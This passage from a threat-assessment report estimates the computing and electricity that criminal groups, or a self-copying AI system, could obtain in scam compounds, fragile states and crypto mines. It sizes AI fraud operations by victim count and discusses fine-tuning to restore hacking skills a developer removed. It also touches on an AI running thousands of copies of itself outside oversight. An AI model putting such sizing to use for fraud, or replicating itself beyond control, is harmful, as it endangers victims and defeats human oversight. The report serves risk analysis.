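The H200 test gives a reasonable base for estimating scale. One server runs 64 agents, counting each copy of the model's working process as an agent. Each agent produces 17 tokens, or about 13 words, a second, which is much faster than anyone types.

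No good public figure exists for the number of tokens in a fraud conversation. Suppose that for each reply, the model reads 8,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages, then produces 1,000 tokens of reasoning and text. One H200 server can generate about one such reply a second, or 88,000 a day. If each victim gets 50 replies a day, one server is enough for about 1,760 victims.

| H200 chips | Site power at PUE 1.4 | Agents at 17 tokens/s | Victims at 50 replies a day |
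|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 kW | 64 | 1,800 |
| 100 (12 full servers) | 180 kW | 770 | 21,000 |
| 520 | 1 MW | 4,200 | 115,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 MW | 8,000 | 220,000 |
| 10,000 | 19 MW | 80,000 | 2.2 million |

With B200s, one megawatt would support about 6,700 agents at 32 tokens a second, or 300,000 victims. The victim estimates assume messages arrive evenly around the clock. If they all came within eight hours, the same servers could handle only a third as many victims.

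Agents on long tasks are harder to count. At 100,000 tokens each, the memory limits worked out above allow 8 to 68 agents per H200 server, or roughly 500 to 4,400 per megawatt. But agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to run or websites to load, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime.

K3.1 Pro needs more hardware for each agent. Scaling the B200 result for K2.6 by the number of parameters in use suggests that an eight-chip server would produce about 1,060 output tokens a second, enough for 35 agents at 30 tokens a second each. One megawatt would then support around 1,700 agents, or about 800 at 9 tokens a second if the set-up were as slow as Lambda's.

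A few servers provide ample computing for most criminal uses. A fraud group holding conversations with 20,000 victims would need less than 200 kW, and would probably run out of victims, bank accounts or people to launder the money before it ran out of computing. An AI system running thousands of copies of itself would need about a megawatt or more.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Ordinary full fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, because the chips must hold each parameter at 16 bits, a correction for it, a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the changes. This takes about 16 bytes per parameter, 32 times as much as the 4-bit weights alone. A one-trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, or about 128 H200s including room for the training text. These chips would draw about 250 kW with cooling. K3.1 Pro would need around 360 chips and 700 kW.

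A method that needs much less hardware leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. This takes only somewhat more memory than running the model, so one or two H200 servers should be enough for a trillion-parameter model. It also takes little computing. Some researchers have found 1,000 examples sufficient. If each example had 10,000 tokens and the training went through them three times, K2.6 would need about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. Eight H200s running at 20 per cent of peak could complete that in about an hour.

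Reinforcement learning takes longer. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total, would take one H200 server about 110 days, or 16 servers about a week. Updating the model would add about a day on the 16 servers. The operator also needs ordinary computers on which the model can attempt the tasks, and a reliable way to score the results, which may be the hardest part.

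A run of that size could improve a particular skill, but it would not reproduce what a leading developer does. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by applying reinforcement learning to hundreds of kinds of task, using an undisclosed amount of computing. Fine-tuning could still be useful to a criminal group that wanted a skill the developer had weakened. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. It is uncertain how much training would restore the model's hacking skill.

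### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An illicit site that uses open-weight models will usually be a few months behind the best commercial service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases, and K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

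The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI has measured an average gap of four months since January 2026.

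The estimated gap depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

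A gap of three to ten months is short compared with the time it takes to build an illicit site, and the available models can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

### A stolen closed model

A stolen model could be more capable than any a site could download, but its hardware requirements are much less certain. The leading American developers do not publish their models' parameter counts. They may also run the models with private software on chips that outsiders can't buy, and a thief who had only the weights would have to write replacement software.

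The memory rule still gives a range. A model with five trillion parameters at 4 bits would have 2.5 TB of weights and fit in two B300 servers. One with ten trillion at 8 bits would have 10 TB and need about six servers, which would draw 90 kW before cooling. A site with a modest power supply could run either, if it had the chips and people who could make the model run. Its advantage over open-weight models would be temporary, because if the present gap holds, one of similar ability would be available within a year, probably sooner.

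## Measuring the electricity of scam compounds and weak grids

Nobody publishes meter readings for scam compounds, so estimates of how much computing a site could power have to rely on contracts, utility statements, generator counts and satellite images. The best-documented case is Myawaddy, the Myanmar township on the Thai border that contains Shwe Kokko, KK Park and many smaller compounds. Its electricity has come from Thailand, Myanmar's national grid and on-site generators.

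### Thai contracts and power cuts

A supply contract usually caps the power a customer can draw. Phaicharoen and Boonreak report in *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar* that Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA), a state utility, had an 8 MW contract for Shwe Kokko. The PEA database listed 43.75 MW of contracts for 21 local grids in Myanmar. Petchkaew, in *The world's cyber scam hub in Myanmar gets even dirtier*, also gives 8 MW for the town and says the supply was about to rise to 10 MW. Buyers rarely pay for extra capacity unless they are running short, so peak demand on the line was probably close to 8 MW.

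PEA cut that line and one to the area around KK Park in June 2023, at the Myanmar government's request. Thai supply at least partly resumed a few months later, according to BNI's *Telecom Scamming Operations Restart in Shwe Kokko*. How the power reached the town is unclear, because PEA's January 2025 list of working connections did not include Shwe Kokko's own line. It may have come through Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn, the company that had bought the town's power under the old contract. Thai PBS World names the company as the buyer at another Myawaddy connection in 2025. The activist group Justice For Myanmar identifies it as a militia-owned business and a key supplier to the compounds in *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025).

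On 5 February 2025 PEA disconnected its five remaining supply points. Bangkok Post's *Power cut to scam centres along Myanmar border* gives their total as 20.37 MW. This total is not the load of the scam compounds, because only two of the five points fed Myawaddy, the others supplied the border towns of Payathonzu and Tachileik, and all five also served homes and ordinary businesses. The total also excludes Shwe Kokko's old 8 MW line.

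It is also unclear whether 20.37 MW was the capacity of the lines or their average load, but the average load can be estimated from PEA's revenue. The Nation's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025) reports that the utility expected to lose 600 million baht ($17.84 million) a year. The Nation's *PEA clarifies on supply of electricity to border areas of neighbouring countries* (2025) gives PEA's total sales as 170 billion kilowatt-hours for about 600 billion baht, or 3.5 baht each. At that price, 600 million baht buys an average of 19 MW. However, PEA had also put its Myanmar sales at 800 million baht a year, which would require a price of about 4.5 baht per kilowatt-hour even if the lines delivered 20.37 MW constantly. At that higher price, 600 million baht buys an average of 15 MW. The five points together therefore probably delivered between 15 and 19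 MW on average.

PEA's hourly records could give a better answer. Justice For Myanmar points out that scam compounds work around the clock, so the records should show a rise in constant demand that new homes and lawful businesses can't explain. A computing hall's demand would be even steadier. PEA did not answer the group's questions, and its spokesman said the utility had no power to investigate inside Myanmar.

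### Supply from the Myanmar grid

Justice For Myanmar also obtained figures from Myanmar's power ministry. Between 2019 and 2022, a period that includes the February 2021 coup, grid supply to Karen State rose from about 20 MW to 58 MW. National supply fell by 10 per cent over the same years, and hardly any other area had such an increase.

The extra 38 MW is nearly five times Shwe Kokko's contract, but the compounds can't have used all of it, because Karen State also includes the city of Hpa-An and many other towns. Justice For Myanmar treats the rise only as a possible sign that the junta was selling electricity to the compounds, and cites satellite images in which the main scam sites grew brighter while residential areas darkened. The supply began to fall in 2023, and by March 2025 an energy expert told the group that a compound was unlikely to get much power from the grid.

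### The move to generators

A power cut is a rough test of how much backup power a site has. Shortly before the 2023 cut, the chief of the neighbouring Thai district said Shwe Kokko had five to ten generators. BNI's *Shwe Kokko city, notorious as gambling hub, rely on generators* reported that Chinese residents and wealthy businesses were buying more, while villagers and small firms went without power. Construction continued despite the cut. By December 2024, Shwe Kokko had more than a hundred structures built in the previous two years, and KK Park had added over 20 since February.

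The compounds were better prepared in 2025. A resident of Payathonzu saw large generators arriving in the two days before the cut, and scam centres there kept working when local businesses stopped. A spokesman for the militia that controls Shwe Kokko told Petchkaew that all the scam operations had switched to diesel immediately. A karaoke parlour manager said the town was dimmer, but casinos and scams ran as before because they didn't need much power. The generators therefore only had to cover the essential load, which was probably well below 8 MW. An AI site could not save much by turning off lights, since nearly all its electricity goes to the chips and their cooling.

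Generators also need a constant supply of fuel. Thailand stopped fuel exports to the area soon after cutting the electricity, but smugglers kept bringing diesel across the river. Fuel can run short even in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city. In 2026, DVB, a Burmese news organisation, quoted a factory owner there who had generators but could not get fuel for them.

### From a generator count to megawatts

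Manufacturers rate generators in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), the product of voltage and current. The useful power is normally about 0.8 times that figure, so an 800 kVA machine can deliver 640 kW. A row of ten has an installed capacity of 6.4 MW, but will usually produce much less:

running power = number of generators × kVA × 0.8 × share switched on × average load

Diesel generators need regular maintenance, and a careful operator keeps spares. A worker at Yulong Bay Park, another Myawaddy compound, told Petchkaew that large generators outside the offices ran in rotation to provide power all day. Generators in the residential area stopped between 5 and 8 in the morning for maintenance and refuelling. If half of the ten machines run at a time, at 75 per cent of their rating, they supply 2.4 MW, compared with a combined rating of 6.4 MW for all ten.

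The rating itself may be wrong. Petchkaew describes one model in Shwe Kokko, a Gesan DPR 45, as a 450 kVA generator that could run for over 30 hours at 75 per cent load on a tank of 200 to 250 litres. It would have to produce 8,100 kilowatt-hours from at most 250 litres, or about 32 per litre, but a litre of diesel contains only about 10. A 45 kVA generator would produce 810 kilowatt-hours in the same time, or a little over three per litre, which is normal. The model number also suggests 45 kVA. The machine probably delivers about 36 kW, which is a tenth of what the article implies but still enough for two H200 servers and their cooling.

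### One business with a hundred generators

Petchkaew also saw evidence of Chinese generators of more than 800 kVA in Shwe Kokko's business district, and one worker said that a single big business had over a hundred "of this kind". If the worker was right, that business had at least 64 MW of installed capacity, eight times the town's former supply from Thailand and more than the grid delivered to all of Karen State in 2022. With half the generators running at 75 per cent of capacity, the business would still use 24 MW.

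The size of the workforce makes the claim harder to believe. If each scam worker needs 0.5 kW for a computer, several phones, lighting and a share of the air conditioning, 24 MW would supply 48,000 people and 64 MW would supply 128,000. Ruser cites a 2023 United Nations estimate that at least 120,000 people were in scam compounds throughout Myanmar. One company at Yulong Bay had a little over 500 workers, who would need about 250 kW at the same rate, less than half the output of one large generator.

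The fuel evidence also fits poorly with the 24 MW figure. At a typical 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating 24 MW takes about 155,000 litres of diesel a day, or around five large road tankers. Petchkaew interviewed a smuggler whom Thai police had caught with thirty barrels. If they were ordinary 200-litre drums, they would have powered the business for less than an hour at that rate.

None of this shows that the worker was lying. Another Shwe Kokko worker said that dozens of generators stood next to his building but that he didn't know which ones belonged to his office, so a worker could easily attribute a whole district's generators to one company. The worker at Yulong Bay used the same number, over a hundred, for his whole town. The count could also include small generators. A hundred 45 kVA generators would have an installed capacity of only 3.6 MW, which is plausible for a large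 compound. Petchkaew could not enter the scam centres and warns that the claim is difficult to verify. It is reasonable to accept that Shwe Kokko has many generators, some of them large, but using 64 MW in an estimate would require photographs, fuel records or a second witness who had counted them.

### Solar panels and buildings

Solar panels are easier to count from above than generators under a shelter. Justice For Myanmar found no panels on the roofs of the compounds in March 2025. By December, the US research group C4ADS had seen some in satellite images of 21 compounds in Myawaddy, as Kinetz reports in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (2025). Fourteen of the 21 had expanded during the year. Ordinary residents seem to have adopted solar power faster. A rescue worker in Myawaddy estimates in The Star's *War-torn Myanmar embraces solar to tackle power crisis*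 (2025) that three in four people relied on it.

The area of the panels gives a fair estimate of their output. In a climate like Myanmar's, a square metre averages perhaps 35 watts over day and night. One H200 server, at 15 kW with its cooling, would need more than 400 square metres of panels, plus batteries for the night. A hundred H100s would need about 5,000 square metres, and replacing Shwe Kokko's 8 MW would take 23 hectares. Justice For Myanmar notes that some of the larger compounds cover more than 100 hectares, so there may be room, but panels on that scale would be obvious. The few panels that C4ADS saw more likely supplement the generators.

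Buildings are a poorer guide to electricity use. Myanmar Witness' *Shwe Kokko* (2026) measured the town at 8 to 9 square kilometres, excluding outlying developments such as a water park. The army announced that 322 of the town's buildings were illegal and demolished 77 of them between May and July 2026. Those 77 were almost a quarter of the illegal buildings, but their share of electricity use may have been smaller, because the 57 demolished with machinery appear to have been riverside villas, which use much less power than office towers. Myanmar Witness could not confirm 10 of the demolitions on the official map, and found 11 that the map left out.

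No contract figure is available for KK Park, so the number of workers may be the best starting point. Kinetz gives estimates in the tens of thousands before the army raided the park in October 2025. Twenty thousand people at 0.3 to 0.5 kW each would need 6 to 10 MW, about the same as Shwe Kokko's contract. This power estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and most of the workers have since left. The government said in December that it had demolished 413 of the park's buildings, but satellite images from 4 December showed most of the park wholly or partly intact.

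### Myawaddy's supply and the test loads

The table converts these figures into numbers of H100s at 1.8 kW each, as if the chips could use all of the power, which would be impossible in a real town.

| Supply | Power | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|
| One 45 kVA generator | 36 kW | 20 |
| One 800 kVA generator | 640 kW | 360 |
| Shwe Kokko's Thai contract | 8 MW | 4,400 |
| Planned increase | 10 MW | 5,600 |
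| Five Thai supply points, February 2025 | 20.37 MW | 11,000 |
| Grid supply to Karen State, 2022 | 58 MW | 32,000 |
| A hundred 800 kVA generators (unverified) | 64 MW | 36,000 |

A compound that already has generators could easily power two of the test loads, 8 and 100 H100s. A thousand H100s would need 1.8 MW, or about a quarter of Shwe Kokko's old contract. Three 800 kVA generators could supply that running almost at full power, though a reliable site would need five or six.

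The next size up, 10,000 H100s, would take nearly all the power that Thailand cut at the five border points. Shwe Kokko's 8 MW was close to the 10 MW that a GPT-4-sized training run requires. At 8 MW, the run would take about 130 days on H100s instead of 100, and with newer chips 8 MW would be slightly more than enough. The same supply could run more than 30,000 copies of an AI agent on H200s. But the town was already using the electricity, so a new computing hall would need its own supply or have to displace profitable businesses.

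The smallest frontier cluster in the test loads needs 180 MW, three times Karen State's 2022 grid supply. Shwe Kokko's 8 MW is less than a hundredth of the New Carlisle cluster's 1,037 MW of IT power.

### National grids

A patron who controls a state's grid can offer more electricity than a border militia can. Myanmar's grid is among the larger ones in fragile states. Eleven Media's *Rolling Power Distribution to Be Implemented Amid Rising Electricity Demand* (2026) reports that the country's average daily demand was 4,660 MW in March 2026 and that the government could supply about 3,600 MW, or 77 per cent of it. The 180 MW cluster would take 5 per cent of that supply, and New Carlisle's computers alone would take 29 per cent.

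The gap between installed and running capacity is as wide for Myanmar as a whole as for a row of generators. Myanmar Digital News, a government outlet, lists 70 power stations with 6,725 MW of installed capacity but says they could deliver about 4,000 MW at best. Damaged power lines and gas shortages reduce the total further. In The Star's *Myanmar junta says rebel attacks and gas shortages worsen power crisis* (2025), the power ministry attributes a shortfall of 1,009 MW to the destruction of 14 transmission links.

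Many other fragile states have much less. Older figures, accurate only to an order of magnitude, put the available supply at no more than a few hundred megawatts each in Somalia and Haiti, and around 1,000 MW or less each in Afghanistan and Yemen. Somalia has separate local networks run by private companies instead of a national grid. Afghanistan imports most of its electricity from its neighbours, who could stop a large new user by cutting the supply. A 180 MW cluster might need most of the power in Somalia or Haiti, and a site like New Carlisle could need more than the whole supply of any of the four countries. Libya is the exception, with a peak load of roughly 8,000 MW. It could power a frontier cluster in theory, but its grid has a history of blackouts.

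### Outages and favoured users

Annual or daily averages can make a grid look more useful to an AI site than it is. In spring 2026, Myanmar's government promised at least 14 hours of electricity a day outside the main cities. BNI's *Power cuts worsen despite pledges to boost electricity supply* found that some regions were getting only 8 to 10. A site with a thousand H100s and eight hours of grid power a day would have to generate 29 megawatt-hours a day itself or shut down for the other 16 hours. If it shut down, a training run could save its progress and resume, but a 100-day run would take 300 days.

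Conditions had not improved by October. Xinhua's *Myanmar begins rotational power distribution amid rising dry-season demand* (2026) reported on 5 October that the electricity ministry had begun rotating supply between areas because it feared a nationwide breakdown. On 15 October, according to headlines in Myanmar Energy Monitor's *Power and electricity*, residents of the town of Myaungmya were getting 15 minutes of electricity a day.

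Some users get far more electricity than these averages suggest. In November, Myanmar Energy Monitor reported that 19 business groups in Mon State had electricity 24 hours a day. The Star's *Myanmar announces new electricity tariff rates for industries* (2026) reports that businesses can apply for uninterrupted power at 900 kyats per kilowatt-hour, compared with a top rate of 500 for businesses on the ordinary supply. Even this supply can fail when a line breaks, but it is much closer to what a computing site needs than the national average is.

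A national shortage may therefore not matter much to a site with the right patron. If Myanmar had guaranteed 10 MW to a computing hall in March 2026, the share of everyone else's demand that it could meet would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points. Guaranteeing 180 MW would have reduced that share from 77 to 73 per cent and required a substation and transmission line far larger than a border town normally has. Karen State's supply tripled while the country as a whole got less, which shows that tens of megawatts can be diverted. Its supply declined from 2023, which shows how soon such an arrangement can weaken.

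## Judging whether cryptocurrency mines could run AI

Cryptocurrency mines are the largest known computing loads in weakly governed territory. In Abkhazia alone, mining was still using about five times as much power in 2024 as Shwe Kokko once bought from Thailand. This is good evidence that people in such places can get megawatts of electricity to rooms full of machines. It is much weaker evidence that they could run AI, because a mine has a power connection, a building and perhaps guards, but almost never chips that AI can use.

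### What a mining machine does

A Bitcoin mining machine combines a summary of recent transactions with a trial number, scrambles them with a fixed function called SHA-256, and checks whether the result falls below a target. Nearly every attempt fails, so the machine changes the number and tries again. The first miner to find a valid result earns new coins. A modern machine draws about 3.5 kW and makes around 230 trillion attempts a second.

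A Bitcoin mining chip is fast because its designers built the SHA-256 hash function into its circuits, so it cannot run any other program. SHA-256 uses no multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in running a language model, and the chip has no memory for a model's weights, so even 10,000 mining machines could not run one.

Some currencies other than Bitcoin could be mined with ordinary graphics cards, which can also run AI. The most important was Ethereum, which ended mining in September 2022. A leftover mining rig with six 8 GB cards has 48 GB of memory, enough for a small open-weight model but not for any of the leading ones. An analyst should therefore check which currency a mine produces, though it will usually be Bitcoin.

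### How much power the mines use

News reports often confuse power with energy. Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* gives the consumption of a 49-machine farm as 162 kWh, which is an amount of energy. If the figure should be 162 kW, each machine would draw 3.3 kW, which is normal. Other figures make no sense in any unit. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that mining equipment uses as much electricity in an hour as 440 Tehran homes, but he didn't say how many machines that covered. If he meant one machine, each home would be using only about 8 watts.

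The estimates for Abkhazia are the most consistent. Alper reports in *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down ‘All Large Crypto Mining Farms’* that in November 2024 the energy minister said a test by the power company had shown miners using 40 to 45 MW. JAMnews reports that the head of the same company put mining's consumption at 350 million kWh, an average of 40 MW if the figure covers a full year. If it covers only a winter, the average would be about twice as high. The two estimates also aren't independent, since both come from the power company.

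Mining in Abkhazia was probably larger before that. Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025) reports that annual consumption fell from almost 3 billion kWh in 2022, the peak of mining, to almost 2.1 billion. That drop equals an average load of about 100 MW. Blackouts and energy saving may explain some of it, and Caucasian Knot warns that the power company's data are not enough to determine how much miners were to blame.

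Estimates of the power used by Libya's mines differ far more. The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025) gives 0.855 billion kWh a year, an average of 98 MW. Yousef, in *Blame It on the Bitcoin*, puts Libya's share of world Bitcoin production in 2021 at 0.6 per cent and the world's mining at 97 billion kWh a year, which together imply 66 MW, although cheap power may have encouraged Libyans to keep older, less efficient machines. Libya's prime minister has spoken of 1,000 to 1,500 MW "per operation", which would make a single Libyan mine as large as the biggest AI data centres. He may have meant the national total, but even that would be at least ten times the other estimates. Officials also have a reason to exaggerate, since they can blame miners for Libya's power shortages. Yousef notes that the shortages long predate Bitcoin and that some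 analysts have traced mining to buildings that house government offices.

Iran governs most of its territory firmly but has struggled to police miners, and its totals are the largest. The head of Tehran Province's electricity distributor, quoted by WANA, counted about 427,000 active machines using more than 1,400 MW. In July 2025 an official of Tavanir, the state power company, told Iran International that miners used nearly 2,000 MW. Tavanir also said that demand fell by 2,400 MW during an internet outage linked to the conflict with Israel because more than 900,000 illegal machines went offline. The fall suggests that miners use a lot of power, since they need the internet to get paid, but the war may also have reduced demand by closing offices and factories.

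Iranian authorities seized more than 240,000 machines in the three years to March 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*, and Tavanir estimated that these had used 800 MW. Adding that load to the current estimate would overstate it, because the seized machines are no longer running. Seizure counts can also be wrong. Libyan forces reportedly seized 100,000 machines in one 2023 operation, but at 3.3 kW each these would have drawn 330 MW, more than three times the higher of the two estimates for the whole country.

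The best-known figure for Transnistria comes from the website of the offshore company Goweb International, which claimed to have 40 MW and compared this to six or eight mining farms. *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites this claim and a report that Goweb spent $8.7 million on mining equipment for the region in January 2018. That sum would buy about 7 MW of machines at 2024 prices, so the claim needs better support, though prices in 2018 were different.

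The clearest case of a single large site is the mine beside Virunga National Park in eastern Congo, where armed groups control much of the countryside. It started in September 2020 and took electricity directly from a hydroelectric plant at Luviro. Bitcoin Magazine reports that Sébastien Gouspillou, who helped set it up, had travelled the world looking for stranded energy, meaning power with no other buyer. By early 2023 the site had ten shipping containers of 250 to 500 machines each, according to The Block's *Congo national park’s bitcoin mining bet saved it from going bust*. The low end, 2,500 machines, would need about 3 MW if they were older models drawing about 1.3 kW each. Five thousand modern machines would need more than the plant's 14.6 MW, and Re:wild reports that some of the plant's power goes to homes.

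| Place | Estimated running load | Machines seized or identified |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1,400 to 2,400 MW (2025 and undated) | 240,000 in three years to March 2025 |
| Libya | 66 to 98 MW on average (2021 and undated) | over 1,000 in Benghazi, April 2024; reportedly 100,000 in 2023 |
| Abkhazia | 40 to 45 MW (2024) | 2,059 in 2024 |
| Transnistria | 40 MW, claimed by one operator (undated) | no figure |
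| Virunga | 3 to 14 MW (2023) | none; the mine is lawful |

### Why a region's total is not the size of a site

A region's total mining load is a poor guide to how much AI computing its mines could run, because the power may be split among many small sites. At 1.8 kW per H100, Iran's 1,400 MW would power 780,000 chips, enough for five simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size. But the same Iranian official also said that authorities had found 104 illegal farms in Tehran Province, with 1,465 machines drawing 3,359 kW in total. The average farm had 14 machines and drew 32 kW, enough to power two eight-chip AI servers.

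Mines that inspectors find in a crowded province may be smaller than mines elsewhere whose owners have powerful friends. Iran's licensed mines were larger. Fortune (2021) reported that 50 of them used a total of 209 MW. That is about 4 MW per mine, enough for 2,300 H100s at each. But 85 per cent of the country's mining was unlicensed, and the official who gave the 2,000 MW estimate described machines in abandoned homes, empty shops and warehouses.

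Abkhazia's mines are even more scattered. The minister who gave the figure of 40 to 45 MW also said that no large farms were left. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* describes one man with a single 3.5 kW machine on his balcony. Criminal penalties applied only to farms above a certain size, and the interior minister complained that whenever police found one that big, it turned out to have several owners. A farm that JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia* called large in 2023 had 171 machines in a car repair shop, together drawing perhaps 560 kW.

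Mines are also scattered in Malaysia, a well-governed country. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that 3,049 raids found 75,578 machines, an average of about 25 per raid. Scattering suits miners because their machines don't need to communicate. Fourteen machines in each of a hundred buildings earn as much as 1,400 in one hall, and they can use existing wiring instead of needing a new substation. An AI operator could scatter servers this way for inference that runs on single servers, but not for ordinary training.

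### Comparing a mine with an AI cluster

A cryptocurrency mine costs far less to build than a large AI data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites a 2024 investor update from the mining company IREN, which assumed infrastructure costs of $750,000 per megawatt, excluding the machines. IREN also assumed that the machines cost $18.90 and draw 15 watts for every trillion guesses per second, which comes to $1.26 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's figures per megawatt for large AI data centres are about 16 times as high for infrastructure and 20 times as high for machines.

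| | Bitcoin mine | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and electrical works, per MW | $0.75 million | $12 million |
| Machines, per MW | $1.3 million | $26 million |
| Cooling | fans and outside air | cooled, filtered air, or liquid for the newest chips |
| Effect of a power cut | lost income while it lasts | lost income, lost work since the last save, slow restart |
| Network between machines | ordinary cables | very fast links for training; ordinary ones for separate inference servers |
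| Internet traffic | tiny | small for text; large for moving models and data |
| Staff | electricians and people who swap machines | the same, plus engineers for servers, networks and AI software |

Mines already remove a lot of heat from small spaces, so heat density is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Each container at Virunga must have given off at least 300 kW in the floor space of a lorry trailer, while a cabinet of four H100 servers gives off about 41 kW. But mines cool their machines by blowing outside air through them, and those machines tolerate dust and high temperatures and are cheap to replace. An AI server ruined by the same airflow would cost much more to replace.

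Cryptocurrency mining tolerates power cuts better than AI computing does because each guess in mining is independent. A mining machine that is off for six hours loses only the guesses it would have made in that time. After a power cut, an AI training run has to reload its last saved state, and an agent in the middle of a task may fail.

An hour of downtime also loses an AI operator about ten times as much revenue as it loses a miner. RUSI estimates that mining one Bitcoin took 854,403 kWh in late 2024, when the coin was priced at about $97,000, so one megawatt earned a miner about $114 an hour. The same megawatt could power 556 H100s, which would earn about $1,100 an hour at the rate Epoch AI uses, $2 an hour each.

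The cheap electricity that draws miners to these regions therefore matters much less to an AI site. At the 4.3 cents per kWh that Transnistria once advertised, electricity would cost 38 per cent of a mine's late-2024 income but only 4 per cent of the AI site's.

### What listed miners kept and what they replaced

Publicly traded mining companies have been converting sites to AI since 2024, with all the engineers and credit they need. Their main contribution is the power connection. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs* describes American miners such as CleanSpark and MARA turning their grid connections into AI data-centre assets worth billions, and miners signing $6.6 billion leases with technology companies. Those connections are valuable because they are legal and under contract, and because getting a new one in the United States can take years.

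Most of the rest has to be new. In June 2024 Core Scientific, another American miner, agreed to modify several sites to hold about 200 MW of chips for the cloud company CoreWeave, which would pay for the work. For a contract with Microsoft announced in November 2025, IREN planned new liquid-cooled halls with 200 MW of IT power at its mining campus in Childress, Texas, and ordered about $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment. That is $29 million per megawatt, close to Epoch AI's general rate and almost 40 times what IREN had budgeted for a megawatt of mining infrastructure a year earlier.

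Taking over a mine therefore saves little money. A site for 1,000 H100s would cost about $49 million at Epoch AI's rates. Even if the buyer could reuse everything in a 1.8 MW mine except the mining machines, the saving would be about $1.4 million, or less than 3 per cent. The time saved could matter more, since transformers and a working power line are slow to obtain in a border zone.

### Which test loads a converted mine could take

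A single site's connection sets the limit, so the relevant figure is the largest mine of known size in each place.

| Place | Largest site with a usable figure | H100s the connection could power |
|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia | 171 machines, about 0.56 MW (2023) | 310 |
| Libya | just over 1,000 machines, about 3.3 MW (2024) | 1,800 |
| Iran | average licensed mine, 4.2 MW (2021) | 2,300 |
| Transnistria | 5 to 7 MW, if Goweb's 40 MW was real and split among six to eight farms | 2,800 to 3,700 |
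| Virunga | 3 to 14 MW (2023) | 1,800 to 8,000 |

Even small mines could power the two smallest test loads. Five modern mining machines use more electricity than one H100 server with its cooling, and the 162 kW supply to the barn that held 49 machines in Abkhazia could power about 90 H100s. A thousand H100s need 1.8 MW, which the larger mines in Libya, Iran, Transnistria and Congo probably had. The operator would have to refit the hall and, in most of these places, add backup power. In early 2025, for instance, Abkhazia expected to run out of electricity by mid-February even with six-hour rolling blackouts.

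None of the documented mines could clearly run 10,000 H100s, which need 18 MW. The Luviro plant would be too small even if every home it serves were disconnected. Abkhazia's total mining load was more than twice the requirement, so its grid could have supplied the power, but only through hundreds of connections. Bringing 18 MW to one building would require a new substation and the open support of the authorities.

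A breakaway region could not power a frontier cluster. Abkhazia uses an average of about 240 MW of electricity, and the smallest frontier cluster would take three-quarters of it. Transnistria has a power station rated at 2,500 MW, but the station depended on free Russian gas. After that supply stopped in January 2025, the Government of Moldova reported that the region used 4.42 million kWh on 25 January, an average of 184 MW, with five-hour power cuts every day. The smallest frontier cluster would have needed nearly all of that.

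Miners are also among the first to lose their electricity in a shortage. Transnistria passed a law in 2018 to attract them but repealed it because of the gas crisis, Radio Moldova reports. Abkhazia, which also legalised mining for a time, has banned the use and import of mining machines until the end of 2026. On 2 December 2026 Iran's parliament approved an article under which unauthorised miners would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy they used, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

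An AI site would have the same political weakness as a mine, since it would take power from homes and employ few people. A raid would cost its owner far more, because the servers for 1,000 H100s are worth about $34 million, against $2.3 million for mining machines that use the same amount of electricity. But an AI site could also pay more for protection. Libyan militias already give miners secure sites, electricity and internet access for a share of the profits, according to Libyan Express' *Libya’s crypto boom goes underground*. If an AI site's work was worth the market rent of its chips, it could pay a militia 20 cents per kWh, nearly double a mine's entire income, and still keep four-fifths of its own income.

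## Costing off-grid power from diesel, solar and stranded gas

An operator who can't get a favoured grid connection, or expects to lose one, has to generate electricity on site. Diesel is the quickest source to set up but the most expensive to run. Solar panels, gas from oil wells and small hydropower cost less per kilowatt-hour, but they need either a large upfront investment or a particular location.

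### Diesel

At 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a one-megawatt generator running continuously burns about 6,500 litres a day. A road tanker carries roughly 32,000 litres, so a 10 MW site would need about two tankers a day and a 1,000 MW site about 200, or one every seven minutes.

| Test load (H100s) | Site power | Diesel per day | Deliveries | Fuel per day at $1 to $2.50 a litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
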